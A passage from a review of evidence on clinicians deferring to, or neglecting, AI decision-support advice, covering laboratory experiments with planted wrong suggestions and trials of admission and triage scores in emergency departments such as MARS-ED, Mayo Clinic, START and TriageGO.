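When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed about equally well, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would conclude that experience made no difference. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were also the most easily led into rating a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

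Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, which Diagnostic Imaging reported as an important limitation. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones. Some of the experts' advantage may also come from being better at reading mammograms rather than from being warier of computers.

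A separate mammography experiment measured what happens when the AI gives no warning, rather than a wrong suggestion. Radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI failed to mark a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so to some extent they had stopped looking rather than weighed the evidence and agreed with the AI. A low admission score could similarly lead a nurse with a full waiting room to pay less attention to a patient.

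Skill also mattered in a German experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), which tested 133 nurses and 77 physicians on photographs of chronic wounds. They judged whether moisture had softened the skin at the wound's edge, in six images without a recommendation and six with one. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned the participants that this could happen. On average they agreed with about 39 per cent of the wrong recommendations, counting each "not sure" as half an agreement.

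People with certified wound-care training agreed with 29 per cent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46 per cent for people without it. Those who had done better on the first six images were also harder to mislead. This is a problem for anyone introducing such a tool, because the people it could help most are also the least able to reject its mistakes.

The difference between the professions is much less certain. Physicians agreed with 38 per cent of the wrong recommendations and nurses with 39 per cent. Physicians did nine points better only after Kücking and colleagues adjusted for training and other factors. Participants who thought the system more useful also agreed with more of its errors, but they rated its usefulness at the end of the experiment and may have rated it highly because they had agreed with it.

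Neither finding was replicated in a later paper on what looks like a slightly larger version of the same experiment. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), 223 clinicians made 1,338 decisions, and neither profession nor trust in AI had a significant effect on accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were ten times higher with a correct recommendation than with a wrong one. If clinicians were right half the time with wrong advice, that would make them right about 91 per cent of the time with correct advice. The clinicians' own characteristics had much smaller effects, with longer work experience multiplying the odds by 1.9 and a relevant qualification by 1.4.

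The older experiments are still relevant even though AI models have improved greatly since 2023. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong, so the results describe how people responded to an error, regardless of how often a current model would make one. Clinicians may respond differently now, though, because many of them have used AI much more since then.

### Explanations that do not expose the error

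Regulators have encouraged developers to explain their models' predictions, on the theory that clinicians who see the reasoning will catch the mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

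The clinicians assessed two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy on these was 73.0 per cent. They assessed three more with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which marked the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

Compared with clinicians' unaided baseline, the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2.3 points between the biased model's results with and without explanations was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Explanations might still reduce the harm modestly, but the interval rules out a benefit large enough to eliminate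 it.

In an interview for MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, Jabbour said the explanations showed that the biased model focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. Her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model, but they did not. Most of the lost accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions their patients did not have.

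Jabbour and colleagues' figures also give a rough estimate of what share of a model's predictions can be biased before it stops helping. If good predictions add 2.9 points and biased ones subtract 11.3, the gain disappears once biased predictions make up 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) of the total, or about one in five. With explanations the limit rises to about one in three, partly because explanations made the good predictions more useful. This estimate treats every error as equally serious, so it sets the limit too high for a model used to reassure doctors about discharge.

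More recent work on large language models appears more favorable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. A control group worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers added no errors to GPT-4's output and left in the ones it made. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The other two formats produced no significant gain.

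Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong, but their figures for wrong diagnoses only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice 30.4 per cent of the time and the plain answer, which had almost no explanation, 30.6 per cent of the time. They did worse with the list of five diagnoses, following its wrong first choice 80 per cent of the time. They may have treated the list as complete and stopped looking for other possibilities.

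Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning seems to have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it used that format, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75 per cent when it gave the plain answer. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant, though an analysis that included every case and adjusted for correctness still favoured it. Only four of the 20 step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, too few to show how well the reasoning helps clinicians spot errors.

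An explanation of an admission score is usually closer to Morey's annotations than to a paragraph of reasoning. It might list an age of 34, a walk-in arrival and no earlier hospital stays as the reasons for a low score. All three could be true, and the nurse still couldn't tell from the list that the patient's oxygen reading had never reached the model.

### Training and warnings

Another idea is to teach clinicians how AI goes wrong before they use it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a test by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted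 ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors had significantly lower scores for diagnostic reasoning.

Twenty hours of training therefore did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice, even when they were free to ignore the tool. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group working without advice, so part of the difference comes from the benefit of correct advice, as in the mammogram experiment.

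Training in the clinical task itself looks more promising in the German wound experiment, but that training was not randomly assigned, and nurses who seek a certificate in wound care probably differ from their colleagues in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives another reason to doubt general lessons in avoiding bias. It reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results.

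Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried warning physicians at the moment of decision, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Their randomised trial included 72 physicians, all trained in AI. Each physician assessed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone.

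The treatment group also received two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to show physicians roughly how far to trust it in general. The other was an accuracy rating for the specific case, shown as a number with a red, amber or green light. This rating was the mean of ratings from three language models of different families. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the physicians' reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

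This countermeasure has the best evidence of those tested against wrong advice, because the researchers assigned it at random and it raised scores overall. It is also reassuring that the gain covers all six cases, because a warning that made physicians distrust everything would have lowered their scores on the three where ChatGPT was right. Such under-reliance is a real danger. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

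The size of the effect is still uncertain, since the interval runs from barely useful to large. The word "nudge" understates what the physicians received, because the traffic light amounted to a second opinion from three other models. Those models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice, but they might not detect a mistake that they would all make themselves. The trial also tested the two cues together, so either could be responsible for the gain.

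An equivalent for admission scores would also need a source of independent judgement. Three models trained on the same hospital's records would mostly make the same errors, and if the oxygen readings stopped arriving, all three could give the same falsely low score with a green light beside it. A simpler cue could show which vital signs are missing, and a hospital could also hide its model's least certain predictions. None of the experiments described here tested either approach with admission scores.

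### Own judgement first, score second

A hospital could also show the score only after the nurse has recorded her own view. She would then have examined the patient without the score's influence and could compare it with her own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* sets out the hypothesis that people who commit to a judgement first should comply less with a wrong recommendation and be more accurate.

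Wrong advice can change a judgement that someone has already made. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants interpreted X-rays on their own and then saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose almost as much with correct feedback (13.0 points) but fell by 9.6 points with wrong feedback, which fits the pattern among inexperienced radiologists.

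The 4.8-point loss in the X-ray study is smaller than the 11.3-point loss in Jabbour's experiment, where clinicians saw the prediction along with the case. Judging before seeing the AI may not explain the difference, because the tasks, participants and errors also differed. Everyone in the X-ray study judged first, so it had no comparison group that saw the AI at the start.

Forming a hypothesis before seeing the system's suggestion may help protect doctors from bad advice, but it may also make them slower to accept good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, and hardly at all if they saw them afterwards. Sánchez favours forming a hypothesis before consulting the system, but presents this as a proposed pattern whose effects no one has estimated.

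At triage, it is probably better for clinicians to make their own judgement before seeing the score when it could influence care. This adds little work, since the Mount Sinai nurses managed it at every triage. In MARS-ED, a trial in a working emergency department, physicians saw the score only after forming a plan. The order matters much less when the score goes straight to a bed manager, because the nurse and doctor need not see it at all.

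### From vignettes to the triage desk

Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or ones with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. The size of the harm does seem uncertain, but its existence is harder to dismiss, because nursing students, radiologists, wound specialists and hospital doctors all did worse on very different tasks when the advice was wrong.

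A sharp drop in clinicians' accuracy when advice is wrong doesn't predict a department's average results, as mammography research in the laboratory and in practice illustrates. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Yet in the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, with no loss of specificity. Radiologists may defer to bad advice and still do better overall if bad advice is rare and good advice finds cancers they would have missed.

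How often triage staff would get bad advice depends on what they see. Researchers made 30 per cent of the main set of suggestions wrong in the mammogram experiment and half of them wrong in the wound experiment. Those rates are less unrealistic than they sound, because 39 per cent of the flags were wrong at the 0.30 threshold in Nover and colleagues' study. A nurse who sees only the flags would meet errors about as often as the people in these experiments did. She would have many chances to learn that a flag can be wrong, and might start ignoring flags altogether.

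Doctors admitted only about one in 14 patients who scored below the same threshold, so a nurse could go through most of a shift without seeing a wrong low score. Long runs of correct advice are likely to make people complacent. Kücking and colleagues cite research from outside healthcare in which high reliability and long experience with one system increased trust and worsened users' performance. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, whereas a department's staff might see thousands. An hour-long experiment could easily underestimate complacency about low scores, where deference is most dangerous.

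It is also less clear what counts as wrong for an admission score than for a mammogram, which belongs in one category or another. A patient with a well-calibrated score of 0.62 may go home even though the model made no error. An experimenter would have to choose clearly misleading scores, such as 0.08 for a woman with low oxygen and a racing pulse. The experimenter would also need a standard for judging answers, and a panel of experienced clinicians might serve better than the recorded dispositions.

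Clinicians probably handle wrong advice worse in these experiments than they would in practice, because there is no real patient. A triage nurse can see that a man is grey and sweating, ask him another question or take his blood pressure again. Someone reading a vignette cannot collect more evidence, and nobody will be hurt if the answer is wrong. Participants may also try less hard, although Morey and colleagues did not think lack of effort explained their results.

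Time pressure works in the other direction. The usual reason for concern, given by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, is that people short of time have less mental capacity left for checking. Kücking and colleagues deliberately removed workload and time pressure from their wound task, and participants still accepted more than a third of the wrong recommendations, whereas a triage nurse works with a queue, a noisy room and constant interruptions.

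Morey relied on students, but wrong advice could also mislead experienced nurses about who will be admitted. The wound experiment suggests that weak performers are easier to mislead, and many triage nurses are not good at predicting admission. They know far more about sick patients than undergraduates do, but predicting admission is a separate skill. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nurses at triage identify few admissions partly because they have less information than other emergency staff.

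Deferring to the score would not always be a mistake, either. The Mount Sinai model predicted admission better than the nurses did, so a nurse who always copied it would become more accurate on average. Deferring is dangerous when the model is wrong and the nurse could have known it, as with the patients whom Morey's participants assessed easily on their own. Experiments on admission scores would need to include enough of these cases.

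### The planned trial at Boston Children's Hospital

One registered trial, Boston Children's Hospital's *Effect of Predictive Model on ED Physician Assessments of Patient Disposition* (NCT06434220), would come close to this. The hospital plans to recruit ten of its senior emergency physicians, who would use live data to assess real patients they were not treating, within an hour of each patient's arrival. Each physician would first estimate the patient's disposition without help, then see a model's prediction and the factors behind it, and estimate again.

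Some predictions would come from the hospital's existing model and others from a version adjusted to perform equally well across patient groups. The researchers want to know how often physicians follow each version, how accurate the physicians' own predictions become and whether the adjusted version makes those predictions fairer. These physicians are not involved in the patients' care, so their answers would not change the dispositions used to score those answers.

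Earlier work at the hospital suggests that physicians' own opinions could add to the model's predictions. Of the patients whom physicians expected to be admitted, 66 per cent were, compared with 73 per cent for the model and 86 per cent for a combination of the two. Without the matching sensitivities, these figures do not prove that the combination was better overall, and at Mount Sinai a simple combination of model and nurse did not help. But if physicians in Boston do have information that the model lacks, a physician who merely repeats the model's score makes no use of it.

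The trial would use the models' real predictions, with no planted errors. Some would still be wrong, and the researchers could measure how often physicians abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong prediction. With ten participants, however, such cases may be few, and the most dangerous kind, a very low score for a seriously ill patient, may hardly appear. Every physician would also make an estimate before seeing the score, so the trial could not compare this with showing the score first.

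Boston Children's Hospital planned to run its study from 1 May to 1 September 2026. Both dates have passed, but a public trial directory lists the study as not yet recruiting. The hospital already uses the model's predictions to coordinate beds.

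## Trials and rollouts in working emergency departments

Several hospitals have shown computer predictions to clinicians treating real patients and recorded what changed. In most of these hospitals, staff seem to have taken little notice of the predictions, although the laboratory experiments suggested that the main danger would be staff following them too readily. The clearest exception is a US tool that recommends an acuity level to the triage nurse.

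Studies in working emergency departments are still scarce. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 eligible studies published up to February 2025. Twenty evaluated a system in some way, but only eight tested it live or prospectively, and seven relied entirely on past records.

### One changed treatment plan in 644

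MARS-ED, at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands, has the strongest design because it randomised individual patients. Its model, RISKINDEX, predicts death within 31 days, not admission. The model uses age, sex and at least four routine laboratory results from the first two hours of the visit, so its score is available later than a triage score.

The internal medicine physician treating each patient examined them, formed a preliminary plan and answered questions about how ill they seemed. In the intervention group, the physician then saw the score beside the average risk for someone of the same age and sex, and could change anything in the plan.

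According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), physicians saw a score for 644 patients and changed the treatment plan for one of them. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the control group of 659 patients, and 45 patients died in each group.

The score contained information that the physicians lacked. Its AUC for death was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the physicians' own answers. The score was higher than the physician expected for 26.6 per cent of patients (about 170) and lower for 24.6 per cent. After seeing it, physicians changed the plan for at most one of the patients whose score was higher than expected.

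Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with one change in 644 patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is just under 1 per cent. The trial was too small to rule out a difference in deaths, but it does show that physicians very rarely acted on the score at the time.

It is less clear whether the physicians were wrong to keep their plans unchanged. The score estimates a patient's risk of death but doesn't recommend any action, so disregarding it is not necessarily under-reliance. A physician who learns that a frail man's risk is 20 per cent instead of 10 may already be giving him every treatment likely to help. Some of the physicians also rated how much the score added, and their ratings were low. MARS-ED therefore gives good evidence that physicians disregarded the score, but much weaker evidence that this harmed patients.

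### An accurate dashboard that staff seldom used

Leiden University Medical Center, also in the Netherlands, gave its emergency staff a model that predicted admission itself. The department sees about 23,000 patients a year. A web page showed each patient's probability of admission and of discharge, starting shortly after arrival and updating every five minutes. Any emergency clinician could open the page and decide how to use the probabilities.

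In preparation, emergency physicians, nurses and specialists from other departments shaped the page in three focus groups, and 22 people helped decide what training staff would need. The clinicians did not want extra decision rules at this stage, so the hospital attached no recommendation or required step to the probabilities.

After four months, 25 staff answered a survey. About half said they rarely used the tool and 17 per cent said they never had. The sample is small, and recalled use is less reliable than a log of page views, but the staff gave convincing reasons for not using it more. They had to open the page separately from the patient record at the start of each shift. Nurses could foresee a likely admission but had no authority to admit anyone. Physicians had the authority but often waited for test results, a specialist's agreement or a supervisor's opinion. A high predicted probability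 of admission did not reserve a bed or start a transfer, and the hospital had no central bed coordinator with the power to do either.

The model stayed accurate and well calibrated throughout, but after using it, staff were less convinced that a real-time dashboard could support their daily work. The drop seemed larger among nurses. The share of patients who stayed more than four hours rose from 19.8 per cent before the launch to 26.1 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant link between the tool and length of stay, and staff used the tool so little that there is no good reason to attribute the rise to it.

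*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, published in *Nature Medicine*, describes a four-week 2026 pilot of Shaked, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The researchers concluded that Shaked had fitted safely into care, but clinicians used it less and less over the four weeks.

The tool appears to be the one listed in a trial directory (Syfrah, 2025) at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa. That system reads the electronic record and suggests diagnoses and treatments to physicians, who make the final decision. The planned study compares patients whose physicians see the suggestions with patients whose physicians do not, and the main outcome is length of stay.

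Three weeks before the pilot appeared, a group that supports the hospital gave a much more enthusiastic account. AFORAM's *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (2026) credits Shaked with helping physicians to recognise unusual cases within seconds and with reducing waiting times. Both accounts could be true. Physicians might sensibly have stopped consulting Shaked about ordinary patients and kept it for puzzling ones. They might also have stopped because it added little to what they already knew. The fall in total consultations fits either explanation. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to know which patients the physicians still asked about.

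### Scores for the people who manage patient flow

Two other groups gave admission scores to senior staff whose job included moving patients through the department. Mayo Clinic tested this at its Saint Marys hospital in Rochester, Minnesota. The model estimated each adult's chance of admission when they were triaged and updated it every 15 minutes. The scores appeared on the main patient list, but only a team that helps settle dispositions and the senior doctor coordinating admissions that day could see them. They could use the scores to choose whom to see first and whom to try to send home.

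Mayo displayed and hid the scores in alternating two-week periods. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study of Emergency Department AI Prediction Impact*, a copy of the study's registry entry, lists 141 days with the scores displayed and 141 with them hidden. The results come from a *Nature Communications* paper by Ryu, Ayanian and colleagues, which the AI consultancy OwnYourAI summarises in its *Enterprise AI Analysis*. Across 54,394 visits, the median stay was 303 minutes when the scores were hidden and 291 minutes when they were displayed, a reduction of 4 per cent. The share of patients who came back within 72 hours did not rise.

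The researchers expected the team to send more patients home each day when it could see the scores, but this number, their primary outcome, did not change. That makes the 12-minute difference harder to interpret. The team may have sped up admissions instead, or spent less time on patients who were bound to stay. The difference could also come from the fortnights themselves. Patients who arrive in the same fortnight face the same staffing, wards and wave of influenza, so the study is closer to a comparison of about 20 blocks of time than of 54,394 separate patients. If the statistical test treated every visit as independent, its P value of less than 0.001 overstates the certainty.

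The steady return rate is reassuring only about large harms. Suppose 18,000 patients went home in each arm and 3 per cent of them would normally return within 72 hours. Even if their outcomes were independent, the study would have needed about five extra returns per 1,000 discharges to detect a rise reliably. If misleadingly low scores caused one unsafe discharge in 1,000, the return rate would look unchanged. The rate would also exclude patients who went to a different hospital or died at home.

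Hospitalists, who specialise in inpatient care, mostly found the tool helpful for prioritising their work, while most emergency clinicians found it neither helpful nor harmful. Mayo deployed an admission model at six departments in early 2023, according to *Real-World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction Ai Model*, but the display study covers only this department.

A 12-minute gain is useful in a crowded department, but a hospital may not need machine learning to get it. INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026) describes another field trial at Mayo Clinic, in which staff decided directly from a checklist of facts already collected at triage where in the department each patient should receive care. Length of stay fell by 11 minutes. The two trials had different patients and designs, so the figures do not prove that the checklist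 and the model are equally good.

Sydney researchers also linked their START score to a decision. The score adds points for age, means of arrival, main complaint and triage category, and a total above 16 indicates a likely admission. In the 2019 pilot, a researcher told the senior emergency doctor about each patient who scored above 16. After a brief review by that doctor, the search for a bed could start early.

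Ebker-White and colleagues compared 113 patients who went through this process with 113 similar patients admitted in the usual way. The median stay was 301 minutes with the process and 423 without it. The senior doctors decided after 32 minutes instead of 164. The effect is large, but the researchers chose the comparison patients afterwards and studied the same hospital where they had developed the tool.

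Their next study was more rigorous and found a smaller effect. Berendsen Russell, Seimon and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Sydney Triage to Admission Risk Tool (START) to improve patient flow*, randomised days at two other Sydney hospitals, so that senior doctors heard the scores on some days but not others. Of 773 patients, 355 arrived on days with the scores. The time to a decision for admitted patients was 136 minutes with the scores and 182 without, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The median stay for all patients was 351 minutes with the scores and 383 without, but chance could easily account for that difference (the P value is 0.62 in the paper's results and 0.85 in its abstract). About 30 per cent of patients left within four hours on days with the scores, compared with 28 per cent on days without.

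Making the decision 46 minutes sooner therefore did not reliably get patients out of the department sooner. A lack of ward beds is one likely reason. The trial also took place during a wave of COVID-19, which prevented a planned third hospital from taking part and left the trial well short of its target of 1,200 patients. It could therefore have missed a real reduction. The result still undermines the pilot's two-hour saving as a guide to what other hospitals should expect.

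A larger trial may not show how much the score itself contributes. *The Emergency nurse Protocols Initiating Care—Sydney Triage to Admission Risk Tool* (Curtis, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan to introduce START in stages across departments, together with protocols that let nurses begin care. If patients move faster, it could be hard to tell which change was responsible.

### A recommendation inside triage

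Unlike all of these, TriageGO recommends an acuity level, which is what the triage nurse has to decide. It uses triage data to predict three outcomes: critical care (a stay in intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the department, and admission. It recommends level 1 or 2 for patients with a high enough probability of critical care or emergency surgery, and uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5 for everyone else. The recommendation appears within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and the nurse may choose a different level.

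Because of this design, an admission score directly affects how long some patients wait. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, while patients at level 3 usually wait longest for a treatment space.

Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2025) compared the 180 days before the tool's launch with the 180 days after at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system, covering 174,648 visits. The acuity levels shifted considerably. The figures below for levels 3 to 5 come from *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of the same rollout, and those for levels 1 and 2 are the remainder.

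| Acuity level | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Although nurses moved many patients to low acuity, Taylor and colleagues found that they identified more of those who went on to need critical care, 83.1 per cent compared with 78.8 per cent before. They did so while placing a slightly smaller share of all patients in the top two levels. Their identification of patients who needed emergency surgery did not improve. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

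Other changes could explain part of a before-and-after difference. The launches ran from May 2021 to April 2023, so the early "before" periods fell in the first part of the pandemic, when many people with minor complaints stayed away from hospitals. The before and after periods at each site also covered different halves of the year. The table shows 7,840 more visits after the launches. If every extra patient had a minor complaint, the share at levels 4 and 5 would have risen from 23.9 to about 30 per cent without any change in how nurses triaged, which would account for more than half of the shift. It would not explain why the number of patients at level 3 fell by almost 4,500, so the tool probably did change nurses' decisions, though by less than the full before-and-after difference.

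The same doubt applies to the financial case. Levin and colleagues report that revenue rose by $15.4 million. Of that, $12.6 million was extra margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million was if costs rise in proportion to visits. For a department with more demand than it can meet, a tool that shortens stays by 5 per cent would break even at a price of $66.02 a visit under the first assumption and $4.69 under the second.

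Both estimates assume that the tool made room for the extra patients. In the economic model, shortening stays by 5 per cent makes room for about 5 per cent more visits, but visits rose by 9.6 per cent. Even if the model is right, something else must explain nearly half of the increase.

The people who produced this evidence have a stake in the result. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology and licensed it to Radiometer, which belongs to the Danaher Corporation. Danaher funded the economic evaluation. Two of the evaluation's authors, Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, work for a Danaher company. They and the university are entitled to royalties from the technology. Hinson also co-wrote the clinical study, as did Andrew Taylor, who has research funding from another Danaher company. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but no independent group appears to have repeated the study.

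Taylor and colleagues also examined whether nurses' decisions agreed with the recommendations, but agreement cannot separate good judgement from deference. For example, two nurses might each triage 100 patients with a tool that recommends the right level for 90 of them. Both nurses accept 90 recommendations and override ten. The first overrides eight wrong recommendations and two right ones, and ends up with 96 patients at the right level. The second overrides ten right recommendations, accepts every wrong one, and ends up with 80 patients at the right level.

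Linking agreement to accuracy would not show whether nurses defer to the tool. Nurses and models agree most often about patients who are easy to assess, so triage would look better where they agree even if the tool influenced nobody. Measuring deference would require comparing nurses' unaided choices with their choices after a wrong recommendation, as in the laboratory. Nurses still failed to identify about 17 in every 100 patients who needed critical care. The important question about over-trust is how many of those patients a nurse would have identified without a falsely low recommendation from the tool.

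### The Istanbul comparison

The most striking results come from a public hospital in Istanbul. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three triage methods there over 23 days in October 2024, with 6,000 patients in each group. Nurses used either the Emergency Severity Index, the Manchester system or Infermedica, a commercial program that recommends an urgency category based on a patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms. Complications affected 4.4 per cent of the Infermedica group, 7.2 per cent of the Emergency Severity Index group and 10.3 per cent of the Manchester group. The odds of dying in the department were 61 per cent lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system.

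These effects are too large to believe. Boğa excluded patients with unstable vital signs and anyone who needed immediate lifesaving treatment, the patients most likely to die from a delay. It is hard to see how the choice of triage method could more than halve deaths among the rest.

The design gives further reasons for doubt. Boğa calls the study both randomised and observational. A computer picked the 18,000 patients after applying the exclusions, one of which removed anyone who visited more than once during the study. Nobody can know that when a patient first arrives. The ethics committee approved the work as an analysis of routine data in June 2025, seven months after the last patient. But the hospital normally uses a three-colour system, so none of the three methods would have been routine. The paper's definition of "recovered" also includes patients who died in the department, presumably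 because of a drafting error.

Most Infermedica patients also fell into the lowest of three risk categories, and Boğa takes this as a sign of better assessment. If the three patient groups were alike and staff applied the same definition of risk to each, the proportions should have been similar. The difference suggests that the Infermedica patients were healthier to begin with, or that the triage method influenced the classification. Boğa concedes that the study cannot establish cause, and hospitals should give it very little weight.

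### Why experiments find deference and hospitals find neglect

Setting Istanbul aside, the hospital studies differ in ways that help to test the possible reasons for the clash with the laboratory.

| Study | What staff saw | Who saw it | Next step tied to it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS-ED | Risk of death, after a first plan | Treating physician | None | One plan in 644 |
| Leiden | Chance of admission, soon after arrival | Any emergency clinician | None | Little use |
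| Mayo Clinic | Chance of admission, from triage | Disposition team and coordinating doctor | None fixed | Stay 12 minutes shorter, discharges unchanged |
| START, randomised days | Likely admission, at triage | Senior emergency doctor | Brief review, then a bed search | Decision 46 minutes sooner, no clear change in stay |
| TriageGO | Recommended acuity level, at triage | Triage nurse | Nurse must assign a level | More patients at low acuity |

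Timing is the obvious explanation for the MARS-ED result, but it cannot explain the Leiden one. The MARS-ED physicians had already made a plan before they saw the advice, whereas participants in most of the experiments saw it along with the case. In Leiden, the probabilities were available within minutes of arrival, long before most decisions. The X-ray experiment also showed that advice can still influence people who have decided first.

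Differences in who could act on a prediction, and in what action followed, fit the pattern better. In Leiden, the nurses most interested in the predictions could not admit anyone, and a high probability triggered no action. In Sydney, the score went to a doctor who could decide on the spot and whose decision started a search for a bed, and decisions came sooner. TriageGO's recommendation went to someone who already had to choose a triage level for every patient. Saleem and colleagues reached a similar view from the older studies, in which adoption depended more consistently on a good fit with the record system and working routine than on the model's accuracy. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies are few and differ in many other ways.

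A simpler difference between the studies is whether staff saw the prediction. Experimenters show the advice to every participant. In Sydney, a researcher gave the senior doctor the score by phone or in person, which made it nearly as hard to ignore. In Leiden, staff had to open a separate page to see the score, and it could not mislead those who never opened it. Low use in Leiden therefore does not show how its nurses would respond to a wrong probability that they did see.

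The two kinds of study also measure different things. In Morey's experiment, a misleading percentage changed how worried nursing students were, whereas MARS-ED recorded whether physicians changed their treatment. A physician could become much more worried after seeing a high score but leave the treatment plan unchanged because it already covered the danger. If the Maastricht researchers had asked physicians to rate their concern again after seeing the score, they might have found the same susceptibility as in the laboratory.

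The most important difference is that the experimenters measured how people responded when the model was wrong, which the hospital studies mostly did not do. The START pilot comes closest. Of the 155 patients whom the score flagged for admission, 16 did not need it, and senior doctors had agreed with the score on four of those 16. Senior doctors disagreed with the score on 12 flagged patients, and none was free to review another 30. Of these 42 patients, 12 went home. Ebker-White and colleagues do not say whether those 12 were the patients the doctors disagreed about, so the doctors may have caught fewer than 12 of the 16 errors. Even if they were the same patients, a doctor's early view that a patient could go home may have contributed to the discharge.

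A study outside emergency care suggests that neglect and deference can occur together. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model commented on clinicians' notes in 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of encounters, which looks like neglect. The reviewers judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may have planned the same thing before seeing the model's comment, so these 67 cases may not all reflect deference. But a clinic that monitored only overall use would have seen that most advice went unused, and might have concluded that over-trust was not a problem.

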